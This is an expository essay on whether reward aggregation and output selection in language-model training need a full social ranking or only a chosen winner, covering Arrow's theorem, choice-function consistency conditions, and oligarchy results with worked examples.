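# Do reward aggregation and output selection need a full social ranking, or only a chosen best option?

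## What is the difference between a ranking, a winner, a score and a probability distribution?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. Economists and political scientists developed it for elections and public policy. AI researchers have taken it up because developers train language models on the judgments of many people, who often disagree about which of two answers is better. The theory's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a single collective ranking. Whether the theorem matters for AI training depends on whether training needs such a ranking or only something else, such as a best answer.

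A small invented case makes the alternatives concrete. A user asks a language model how to deal with a noisy neighbour, and the model drafts three answers: a suggests a friendly conversation, b a letter to the landlord, and c a few weeks of patience. Three annotators, people whom a developer pays to compare a model's outputs, rank the answers from best to worst:

- Annotator 1: a, b, c
- Annotator 2: b, c, a
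- Annotator 3: c, a, b

Each of these rankings is coherent, but the majority preferences between pairs of answers are not. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c. A consistent ranking would then put a above c, but annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Whichever answer the developer ranks first, two of the three annotators prefer the same other answer to it. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings.

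### Four things a rule can return

An aggregation rule takes individuals' preferences and returns one of four different objects on behalf of the group: a ranking, a winner, a score or a probability distribution.

A social ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. "Complete" means that the ranking relates every pair of options. "Transitive" means that if a is ranked above b and b above c, then a is ranked above c. Three options have 13 such orderings, and the three annotators' majority preferences match none of them because they form a cycle. Other rules, such as the Borda count, do produce an ordering from the same annotators. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it on each person's list. Here each answer gets three points, so the result is a three-way tie. This tie is a valid ordering in which the group considers the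 three answers equally good, whereas in the cycle a majority strictly prefers one answer in every pair.

A rule may instead return only a chosen option, or a set of tied options, from the menu. *Nash without Numbers* (2026), a paper on game theory, gives the standard names: a social choice function determines the winner or winners, while a social welfare function returns a ranking. If a rule picks b for the noisy-neighbour prompt, that pick doesn't show whether a or c comes second. Under certain conditions, though, someone who knew the rule's pick from every possible menu could work out a ranking. Writers on AI do not always follow this usage. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use "social choice function" for a rule that returns a strict ranking, whereas *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses it for a rule that returns one winner. Readers therefore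 need to check what a rule returns before applying a theorem from one paper to a method in another.

The third kind of output is a numerical score for each option. Scores cannot form a cycle, so sorting the options by score gives a social ordering, and any option at the top is a winner. *Jackpot!* describes the voting methods known as scoring rules as sorting the options by score and returning the top one. Scores can also carry information that a ranking lacks. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 for a, b and c give the same ranking as scores of 10, 2 and 1, but b is nearly as good as a in the first case and nearly as bad as c in the second. Whether such gaps mean anything depends on how the scores were produced. Borda points, for instance, are based only on the options' positions in voters' rankings, so they don't measure how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

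Finally, a rule may return a probability distribution, which gives each option a chance of selection. For the three annotators, the even-handed distribution gives each answer one chance in three. A single winner can also be written as a distribution, with all the probability on that option. Options can be sorted by probability, but the resulting order need not express a collective preference. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that on a controversial question fairness may count against always giving the same answer, since any one answer leaves out considerations on some side of the debate. A developer who varies the answers for that reason may give some less often without judging them worse. The paper adds that a rule can return a different type of object from the one people compare. For example,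 annotators can rank single responses while the rule returns a distribution over them.

### Arrow's theorem and the demand for a ranking

Majority comparison fails to rank the three answers, and it is natural to look for a better rule. In 1950 Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, proved that the search cannot succeed on the terms he set. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the theorem is that, with more than two options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

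- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective choice from a menu depends only on how individuals rank the options in that menu. For a menu of two, this means that the verdict on a and c depends only on how each person ranks a against c.
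- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the three annotators revise their rankings to b, a, c; c, a, b; and b, c, a. They have changed only where they place b, since the first annotator still prefers a to c and the other two still prefer c to a. But the Borda count now gives b four points, c three and a two, so it ranks c above a, where before it had them tied. Majority comparison satisfies independence, because a majority vote between a and c takes no account of b.

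Arrow's original paper requires a ranking in its definition of a "social welfare function", a rule that assigns a social ordering to each set of individual orderings, rather than in one of its five numbered conditions. (Those five differ slightly from the modern list because Arrow derived the Pareto condition from two others.) Later authors made the ranking requirement a separate condition so that they could ask what happens without it. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the result as a claim that any rule satisfying the other four conditions must violate transitivity. Majority comparison, for example, handles any set of rankings, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator, but it sometimes produces a cycle.

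Arrow wanted an ordering because he imagined a community that expects to choose repeatedly, with some options unavailable on some occasions. He thought a rational community would order all the options once and then choose the highest-ranked one available each time. This reason has much less force for a group that chooses only once from a single set of options. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow replied in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* that transitivity keeps the outcome from depending on the path by which the group arrives at it.

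Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that only choose a winner, so asking only for a winner does not by itself let a group escape the theorem. The usual response is to weaken independence, which allows many rules that disagree with one another. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count puts option c first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, chooses option a. Ranked pairs, which here breaks a cycle of majority preferences by discarding the narrowest majority, puts option b first. A group that wanted only a winner would still have to decide which of these rules to use.

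### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers fit language models to human judgments mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on a set of example answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

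Annotators first compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. If they rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. The annotator can also be another language model, as in constitutional AI, where a model compares responses according to written principles.

The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network that gives a numerical score r(x, y) to a response y for a prompt x. The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, it puts the probability that an annotator prefers y at

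P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))].

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) raises the higher-scoring response's probability to two thirds, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the formula from a model of how annotators choose. Each annotator has a utility for each response, but random noise disturbs both utilities when the annotator compares two responses, and the annotator picks the one with the higher noisy utility. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry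 formula.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The penalty is small when the preferred response scores much higher and larger when the other response scores higher.

When annotators broadly agree, this is ordinary statistical estimation: their occasional conflicts are noise around a shared standard. When they really do disagree, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting one score to all of their labels becomes a way of aggregating preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one. The noisy-neighbour case shows the difficulty. A two-thirds majority prefers a to b, another b to c and another c to a, and Dong and colleagues show that no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. The training procedure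 returns scores all the same, and so it returns a ranking. (The ranking it settles on has a close connection with the Borda count.)

In the last step the developer trains the language model against the reward model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model),

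where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from that of the model before this step. The weight β sets the price of moving away. (Halpern and colleagues write the same weight as 1/β.) A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it chase high scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The optimal policy for the objective above multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A policy's probabilities therefore determine, up to a constant for each prompt, the scores for which that policy would be optimal. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it still assumes that every response has a score.

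Best-of-n doesn't train the policy further. When a prompt arrives, the system samples n responses, a judge (often a reward model) picks the one it rates best, and the user sees only that one. The set of options is finite and known, and this step seems to need only a winner.

### Elections and reward models

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how far results about voting carry over to reward modelling. In an election, the candidates are few and fixed, theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them, and the aim is to choose a winner or a short list of winners. In reward modelling, the possible prompts and responses are endless, and each annotator sees a small sample of them, with no guarantee about who judges what. The aim is a function that can score any response, including one that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore define a "preference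 modeling voting rule" as a function from a response to a real number, and they restate several voting axioms in terms of scores. For example, Condorcet consistency usually requires a rule to elect any candidate who beats every other in a majority comparison, while their version requires the rule to give that candidate a higher score than the others.

This contrast is sound, but it combines two separate points, one about generalisation and one about the form of the output. The point about generalisation still holds. Halpern and colleagues (2026) say that a learned preference model must extend to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people outside the annotator pool. On the form of the output, reward modelling is closer to Arrow's problem than to an election. Arrow wanted an ordering because the community would not know in advance which options would be available. A developer who fits a reward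 model is in much the same position, since the responses the model will have to compare do not exist yet. Arrow, however, could assume that everyone had already ranked every option that might come up.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model matters only through the policy it helps to produce, and that good aggregation properties in the reward model need not carry over to the policy. Xiao and colleagues say that economists have concentrated on full rankings and political scientists on picking a winner, while generative models need a distribution over responses. This history is rough, because social choice theorists have studied rules that return probability distributions for decades, as Conitzer and colleagues observe. It also leaves out scores, even though the reward model that Xiao and colleagues analyse produces them. They are right, though, that a theorem about one kind of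 output may not apply to another.

A step in the procedure can also receive more information than it uses. Best-of-n with a reward model has a score for every candidate but returns only one response, so having the scores does not show that the step required them. The dispute over Arrow's theorem in AI thus comes down to what a developer needs from the annotators' judgments to fit a reward model, to train a policy, or to pick one of n sampled answers. For each step, that could be a social ordering, a chosen option, a numerical score for each option, or a probability distribution over the options.

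## When does choosing from every menu amount to having a ranking?

Arrow's community, a single person, and a program that picks one answer from each new batch all choose repeatedly from changing menus. It is easier to start with a single chooser, where there are no votes to combine, and ask when its choices amount to a ranking.

Economists describe a chooser by a choice function C. For every non-empty finite menu A, C(A) is the set of one or more options in A that the chooser would accept. If C(A) contains several options, the chooser is content with any of them and can pick one at random. Nobody faces every possible menu (ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more), so C covers what the chooser would do as well as what they have done.

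Three options form four menus of at least two options: three pairs and the full menu. Each pair allows three choice sets and the full menu allows seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 different choice functions. Only 13 match a ranking that allows ties. The rest violate at least one consistency condition.

### Five consistency conditions

Contraction consistency, or α, concerns menus that shrink:

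if x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ B ⊆ A, then x ∈ C(B).

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses brownies when chocolate mousse is also on the menu. This violates α because the diner chooses brownies from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

Expansion consistency, or γ, runs in the other direction:

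if x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B).

A diner might rank pie first, then mousse, then brownies in one mood, and reverse that order in another. The diner accepts any dessert that ranks first among those available in either mood. When only two desserts are available, the diner accepts both. When all three are available, the diner accepts pie and brownies but not mousse, which is never first. These choices satisfy α but violate γ, because the diner accepts mousse when it is offered with just pie or just brownies, but not when it is offered with both.

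The Aizerman condition, named after a researcher at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, concerns the removal of rejected options:

if C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A).

Under the Aizerman condition, removing rejected options must not make another rejected option acceptable. A third diner prefers pie to mousse and mousse to brownies, but cannot decide between pie and brownies. From the full menu, this diner accepts only pie, because mousse loses to pie and brownies lose to mousse. Without the mousse, nothing beats the brownies, so the diner accepts them too. These choices satisfy α and γ but violate the Aizerman condition.

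Path independence, which Charles Plott introduced in 1973, allows a chooser to work in stages:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B).

Path independence means that the chooser can narrow down part of the menu, add the remaining options, and choose again with the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. The third diner violates this condition. Starting with pie and mousse, the diner keeps the pie, then compares it with the brownies and accepts both, which differs from their choice from the full menu. Path independence is equivalent to α and the Aizerman condition together.

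The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is the strongest of the five. In Brandt and Harrenstein's version:

if B ⊆ A and C(A) ∩ B is not empty, then C(B) = C(A) ∩ B.

WARP requires that if a menu shrinks and some of the accepted options remain, the chooser accepts exactly those. A fourth diner prefers pie to mousse but finds brownies too close to each of them to have a preference. This diner accepts pie and brownies from the full menu. When only brownies and mousse are left, the diner accepts both, although WARP would allow only the brownies. The fourth diner satisfies all the other conditions.

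### From consistency to an ordering

Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, collected the known results on these conditions and noted that none of the main results was original. Kretz and Puppe (2025) restate the results in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*. The last column of the table below gives a direct count of the three-option choice functions that meet each set of conditions.

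| Conditions | What the choices amount to | Number out of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| α | The accepted options always include the top option of some strict ranking | 49 |
| α and γ | The accepted options are those that nothing on the menu beats, under a complete relation with no cycle of strict preferences | 25 |
| α and Aizerman | The accepted options are the top options of several strict rankings | 22 |
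| α, γ and Aizerman | As for α and γ, but strict preference is also transitive | 19 |
| WARP | The accepted options are the top options of one ranking, ties allowed | 13 |
| WARP, with exactly one option accepted from each menu | The accepted option is the top option of one strict ranking | 6 |

Every row is an equivalence except the first, which holds in only one direction, although Kretz and Puppe state it as an equivalence too. Suppose a chooser ranks pie first, brownies second and mousse third, and accepts all three from the full menu but only the highest-ranked dessert from any smaller menu. This chooser always accepts the top option, but violates α by accepting brownies from the full menu and refusing them when the only other option is pie.

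The third diner belongs in the second row. This diner's choices come from a relation between pairs that is only acyclic, because the diner strictly prefers pie to mousse and mousse to brownies but does not strictly prefer pie to brownies. Sen proved the equivalence for that row in 1971. The fourth diner's relation is quasi-transitive, meaning that strict preference is transitive but ties need not be. This diner ranks pie equal to brownies and brownies equal to mousse, but prefers pie to mousse. This pattern is natural for a chooser who cannot detect small differences. The diner in two minds has several rankings at once, and no single relation would reproduce the choices.

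Only WARP gives a complete and transitive ranking, as Arrow proved in 1959. Requiring choices to satisfy WARP on every menu is therefore equivalent to requiring such a ranking. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Choice_Functions* contains computer-checked proofs of the WARP result and of the row for several rankings.

### A chooser that always returns one option

The rows differ because a chooser may accept several options from a menu. If it must return exactly one, contraction consistency (α) alone produces a full ranking. Kretz and Puppe state as a lemma that WARP reduces to α for such a chooser.

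Suppose the chooser returns exactly one option from every finite menu and satisfies α. Let x > y mean that it returns x from {x, y}. Then for any two different options x and y, exactly one of x > y and y > x holds.

To see that the relation is transitive, suppose x > y and y > z. The chooser cannot return y from {x, y, z}, because by α it would then return y from {x, y}, where it returns x. It cannot return z either, because it would then return z from {y, z}, where it returns y. So it must return x, and by α it also returns x from {x, z}, which means x > z.

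The ranking also accounts for every choice from a larger menu. If the chooser returns x from a menu A, then by α it returns x from every pair {x, y} with y in A. So x ranks above everything else in A, which means the chooser always returns the highest-ranked option.

With three options, there are 24 ways to choose a single option from each of the four menus. Only six satisfy α, one for each strict ranking. When choices satisfy α, an observer can find the ranking by offering the full menu, removing the chosen option, and repeating with the rest. With five options, this takes four choices.

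The proof depends on the chooser always picking something. A chooser with cyclical preferences could take pie over brownies, brownies over mousse and mousse over pie, and refuse to choose when all three are available. Contraction consistency restricts only accepted options, so refusing doesn't violate it. The Archive of Formal Proofs makes the same point about WARP, which a Condorcet cycle satisfies unless the chooser has to pick something from the full menu.

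The proof also depends on how many menus the chooser faces. If it consistently picks one option from every menu, its choices imply a complete ranking, even if no one writes it down. A single pick from one fixed menu implies no ranking, because there are no other picks to compare it with. With five options, that pick is compatible with 24 of the 120 strict rankings, and the chooser may have no settled preference among the other four.

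Most real records fall between these extremes, and then α can be too weak a test. Suppose an observer sees only the three pairs, with the cyclical choices just described. No pair contains another, so α rules nothing out, yet no ranking fits. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, build on a stronger test that M. K. Richter developed for incomplete records. A chooser who accepts x from a menu containing y reveals x to be at least as good as y, and the test links these comparisons into chains. If the chains show x to be at least as good as everything on some recorded menu, then to pass, the chooser must accept x from that menu. In the cyclical record, brownies are at least as good as mousse and mousse at least as good as pie, so the chooser should accept brownies alongside pie. The chooser takes only the pie, so the record fails. Richter showed that a record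 passes exactly when some ordering can explain it.

### Ranking sets instead of options

Brandt and Harrenstein argue that the usual conditions fit a choice function badly. The function returns a set, while α and γ follow the fate of single options. Their alternative treats the whole accepted set as the thing chosen. The set version of contraction consistency is

if C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) = C(A).

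A preference relation over sets of options can explain the choices exactly when removing rejected options from a menu never changes the accepted set.

The cyclical chooser can meet this standard by accepting all three desserts from the full menu. No smaller menu contains all three, so the set condition imposes nothing further, and the pairwise choices can stay cyclical. The same behaviour violates α, since the chooser accepts brownies from the full menu and refuses them next to pie. Brandt and Harrenstein's interest is in groups, whose majority preferences often look like this. (What α, γ and their relatives do to aggregation rules is a matter for Arrow-style theorems.)

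The proposal does give up the ranking of options, because the relation over sets that the choices reveal is always incomplete. But it only helps a chooser that may return a set. If the chooser must return a single option x, the accepted set is {x}, and the set condition requires it to return x from every smaller menu containing x, which is the same requirement as α. The cyclical chooser can't meet this requirement if it has to pick one dessert from the full menu. Picking the pie contradicts its preference for mousse over pie, and picking either of the other two desserts contradicts another of its preferences.

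### Sen's objection

All these results assume that changing the menu should not change the merits of the remaining options. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

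Bossert and Suzumura discuss two of his examples. In one, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. With two apples in the basket, the same guest takes one. Like the diner with the brownies, the guest accepts an apple from the larger menu and refuses it from the smaller one, but nobody would call this confused.

In the other example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person chooses tea over staying at home. When the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, the person stays at home. The extra option provides information about the host, which Sen called the epistemic value of a menu. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957, in which a restaurant customer prefers salmon to steak until frog's legs on the menu suggest a better kitchen.

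Defenders of the standard conditions reply that such examples describe the options badly. Brandt and Harrenstein consider a modest person who will not take the largest piece of cake, and suggest that this person is choosing a piece together with the pieces left for others. Similarly, in the apple case, "an apple, with one left over" and "the last apple" become different options, and the guest ranks the first above taking nothing and the second below it. For the tea invitation, Bossert and Suzumura separate what the person picks from what may follow. The person prefers tea at a house presumed free of cocaine to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea at a house where people use cocaine. The first invitation could lead to either kind of tea and the second only to the worse kind, so one transitive ranking, with a rule for handling the uncertainty, explains both choices.

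Bossert and Suzumura also offer a method that leaves the options unchanged. They list the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the last apple, and require the chooser to pick the best permitted option. The guest then ranks having an apple above having nothing, but follows a rule against taking the last one.

These replies show that menu-dependent behaviour can come from an ordering, but they are less convincing as a defence of using consistency as a test. If an option's description may include the entire menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no behaviour can violate α. The list of norms has the same weakness, because a list that forbids everything the chooser did not take makes any choices count as rational. Someone has to decide beforehand which features of a menu may count, or the test is empty, and the choices alone cannot settle that. Sen was right on this point, and Bossert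 and Suzumura themselves call his suggestion "well taken".

### When the menus keep changing

Suppose first that nothing about a menu matters except the options on it. A consistent chooser that returns one option can then keep a ranking and consult it for each new menu. It can also run a knockout, comparing two options, keeping the winner, and comparing that with the next option until none are left. With 16 options this takes 15 comparisons, and by path independence the order in which options enter doesn't affect the final choice.

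If Sen's cases are common, a ranking of the bare options gives the wrong answer, because the guest would take the last apple. A knockout that compares options two at a time also fails, since each comparison is itself a menu of two. The guest chooses nothing over the first apple, then nothing over the second, and so ends up with nothing, even though they would take an apple if they saw both in the basket. Such a chooser has to see the whole menu first, and any ranking it uses must be of options described in relation to that menu.

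The difference matters for a judge that picks among a language model's drafts. In the noisy neighbour example, suppose the judge picks the friendly conversation, a, over the letter to the landlord, b, but picks b when draft c, which advises patience, is also present. Perhaps c mentions that the user has already spoken to the neighbour twice, a detail in the prompt that the judge had missed. The switch is then sensible, and a developer can test this explanation by pointing out the detail and offering only a and b. If the judge now picks b, c had supplied information, and a ranking made with that information would have worked for both menus. If it still picks a, c affected the choice in some other way, and the developer should treat the switch as an error unless there is a reason for it, like the rule about the last apple. How often language models switch in this way is an empirical question.

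## Does Arrow's impossibility disappear if the group only has to choose?

When one person chooses consistently, their choices define a ranking of the options. A group might reasonably reject this consistency requirement, and economists have argued since 1954 about whether groups should meet it.

### Buchanan's objection and Arrow's reply

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected to Arrow on the ground that groups differ from people. Circular preferences get in the way of a person's aims, but in Buchanan's view a group has no aims apart from those of its members. He and Gordon Tullock spelled this out in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (available on Econlib) treats a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to members' separate choices. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect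 order in such results, or to think order desirable even if a change of rules could produce it.

In a later account of the dispute, Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, suggested that a cycle may be the best result available. If majority voting settled permanently on one option, the majority would impose its will on the people it outvoted. In a cycle, the losers of one round can join the majority in the next.

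This argument works best for a group that decides the same matter repeatedly. Even there, a Condorcet cycle guarantees only that some majority will prefer another option to whichever one is chosen. The group may not rotate among the options, because whoever decides when the voting stops can hold it at one. A user who asks a language model one question gets one answer, and the annotators who would have preferred another have no later vote in which to change it.

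Arrow's reply was that transitivity makes the outcome independent of the path to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not develop the idea further, but a fourth draft in the noisy-neighbour case shows what he was worried about. Suppose the model also writes d, a clumsier version of c, and every annotator places it directly below c:

- Annotator 1: a, b, c, d
- Annotator 2: b, c, d, a
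- Annotator 3: c, d, a, b

The developer runs a knockout by majority vote. First b beats c, then a beats b, and then d beats a, because annotators 2 and 3 rank d above a. The group chooses d, although all three annotators prefer c to d. If the developer instead starts with d against b, then brings in a, and leaves c until last, c wins under the same three rankings. The outcome depends on the order of the comparisons, so whoever sets that order partly controls the choice.

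So Arrow had a good reason to want more than a rule that returns an answer, but that reason doesn't justify everything he required. Plott's path independence requires strict collective preference to be transitive, but not ties. Amartya Sen had already shown in 1969 that this weaker requirement, quasi-transitivity, is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions.

### Oligarchs and vetoes

Sen noted that people would not generally find his rule attractive. In the same year, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule satisfying quasi-transitivity and Arrow's other conditions has a group of oligarchs. Society strictly prefers one option to a second whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers the second.

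The reason is that the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive. A group is decisive if the collective preference follows it whenever its members all strictly prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else thinks. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. Now suppose G and H are both decisive. Everyone in G prefers x to y, everyone in H prefers y to z, people in both groups prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x. (Someone in G alone can rank the options z, x, y, and someone in H alone y, z, x.) Society strictly prefers x to y because of G and y to z because of H, so it must strictly prefer x to z. By independence, the collective preference between x and z cannot depend on where people rank y, so society strictly prefers x to z whenever everyone in the overlap does and everyone else prefers z to x. A similar argument shows that the overlap is decisive over every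 other pair.

The overlap of two decisive groups is therefore decisive too. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves one smallest decisive group, the oligarchs. Weak Pareto prevents this group from being empty. Each oligarch has a veto. If other people could overrule an oligarch on some pair of options, they would form a decisive group without that oligarch. Its overlap with the oligarchy would then be a decisive group smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible.

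Suppose annotators 1 and 3 are the oligarchs for the original three answers. Both prefer a to b, so the group does too. They disagree about c, so the group treats c as tied with both a and b. A social ordering cannot contain this pattern, because if a ties with c and c ties with b, then a must tie with b. So if ties must be transitive, there can be only one oligarch, who is Arrow's dictator.

An oligarchy that includes everyone is at least fair, but it rarely decides anything, because a single dissenter turns any comparison into a tie. When all three annotators are oligarchs, the group accepts all three options, a, b and c.

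A semiorder is weaker than a full ordering but stronger than a quasi-transitive relation. Each option has a number, and one option is strictly better than another only when its number is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Blair and Pollak proved in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that Arrow's other conditions still imply a dictator when the group preference only has to be a semiorder.

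Gibbard's theorem gives a short proof of this when there are at least four options. A semiorder is quasi-transitive, so there must be oligarchs. Suppose there are two, and both rank a above b and b above c, but one ranks a fourth draft, e, first and the other ranks it last. The group then strictly prefers a to b and b to c, so a's number exceeds c's by more than two thresholds. But the group ties e with both a and c, so e's number is within one threshold of each of theirs. That would put a and c at most two thresholds apart, which is a contradiction, so there cannot be two oligarchs.

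A still weaker requirement is that strict collective preference never form a cycle. This is enough to guarantee an unbeaten option in every finite set of options. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that somebody still has a veto if there are at least three options and at least four people, and the rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions and an extra one called positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if society considers x at least as good as y, and one person's view then shifts in favour of x, society must strictly prefer x to y. The person with the veto can always prevent society from strictly preferring y to x by preferring x to y.

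The argument is short if the rule also treats all options alike, which their theorem does not require. Suppose nobody among four annotators has a veto. Then any three can outvote the fourth. Let two annotators rank the answers a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b. Three of the four prefer a to b and three prefer b to c, so the group strictly prefers a to b and b to c. The annotators split two against two on a and c, and the group must not strictly prefer c to a, because that would create a cycle. The same reasoning applies to any even split in either direction, so every even split must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, if one of the four then becomes indifferent, two votes against one are enough to win. Now add a fourth annotator, who is indifferent between all the answers, to the original three. Every pair splits two against one, so the group's preferences again form the Condorcet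 cycle.

The result here depends heavily on positive responsiveness. Without it, the four annotators could use a rule under which one answer beats another only if at least three of them prefer it. With three answers, this rule never produces a cycle: each annotator can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so four annotators supply at most eight votes, and three links need nine. No annotator has a veto either. But the rule treats a two-to-one vote as a tie, and with four or more answers it can produce a cycle, because four rotated rankings put three votes behind every link.

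To rule out cycles among m options for any number of voters, a group needs a majority larger than (m − 1)/m. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whom Buchanan considered his most important precursor, suggested replacing simple majorities with a requirement of about five sixths. Applied to pairwise comparisons, a five-sixths rule prevents cycles among up to five options. A developer with 16 sampled answers would need a majority of more than 15/16, or about 94%, and most comparisons between reasonable answers would end in ties.

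### Choices without a preference behind them

Gibbard's theorem and the veto theorem concern a group's preference between pairs of options. A group that only chooses might have no such preference, in which case its choice from a large menu would not follow from its choices between pairs. Blair, Bordes and colleagues (1976), in *Impossibility theorems without collective rationality*, dropped the preference and put conditions on the choices themselves. The impossibility results still hold, because a group that chooses from every menu also chooses from menus of two options.

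Suppose the group's choices satisfy contraction consistency, and say that x beats y if the group accepts only x from {x, y}. The group must accept something from every menu, so x, y and z cannot beat one another in a cycle. As with the cyclical dessert chooser, any option accepted from all three would be rejected in one of the pairs, which contraction consistency forbids. The veto theorem therefore applies to the group's pairwise choices if the theorem's extra conditions hold.

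Path independence, which combines contraction consistency with the Aizerman condition, also makes strict preference on pairs transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, contraction consistency excludes y and z from the choice on {x, y, z}, which leaves only x. By the Aizerman condition, removing the rejected option y cannot make z acceptable, so x beats z. With weak Pareto and independence on pairs, this transitivity again implies Gibbard's oligarchy, in which every member has a veto.

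This is awkward for both sides of the original dispute. Arrow wanted transitivity because he wanted path independence, but path independence doesn't guarantee a social ordering. It does lead to oligarchy, so a follower of Buchanan who wants to avoid oligarchy has to accept that some outcomes will depend on the path.

### Independence and consistency in the Borda count

The remaining move is to give up contraction consistency. Kretz and Puppe show what this looks like with seven voters and three options:

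- Two voters: x, y, z
- Two voters: z, x, y
- Three voters: y, z, x

On the full menu, the Borda count gives y eight points, z seven and x six, so the group chooses y. When the count is recomputed for a menu of only x and y, each voter gives one point to the option they prefer, and x wins four to three. This breaks contraction consistency, because the group chooses y from the full menu but not from the smaller one that still contains it.

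A group that recomputes Borda points for each menu satisfies Arrow's independence condition, because it looks only at how voters rank the options on that menu. This condition compares two sets of preferences on one menu, so it is separate from contraction consistency, which keeps preferences fixed and compares two menus.

The Borda count in the earlier noisy-neighbour example violated independence because it ranked all the options once and kept that ranking. With the seven voters, this method chooses y from {x, y} because y has more points overall than x. If the three voters who rank y first swap z and x, so that their rankings become y, x, z, the totals change to nine for x, eight for y and four for z. The group now chooses x from {x, y}, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Choices from a single fixed ranking are always consistent across menus, but here they also depend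 on how voters rank z, which is not on offer.

| | Borda scores computed once from all options | Borda scores recomputed on each menu |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow independence | violated | satisfied |
| Contraction consistency | satisfied | violated |

Arrow himself seems to have confused independence with WARP. To motivate independence, he described an election with candidates x, y, z and w. Two voters rank them in that order and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, x beats z by ten points to eight. If y drops out and first place among the remaining three earns three points, x and z tie at seven. Arrow thought this unreasonable, since every voter ranks y below x. But removing y changes the menu, not the voters' preferences, so, as Kretz and Puppe point out, the example shows a failure of WARP and has no bearing on independence. Some authors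 also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for WARP or a variant of it, which has helped prolong the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about Arrow's story of a candidate who dies after the poll. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, while Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended him in 1991.

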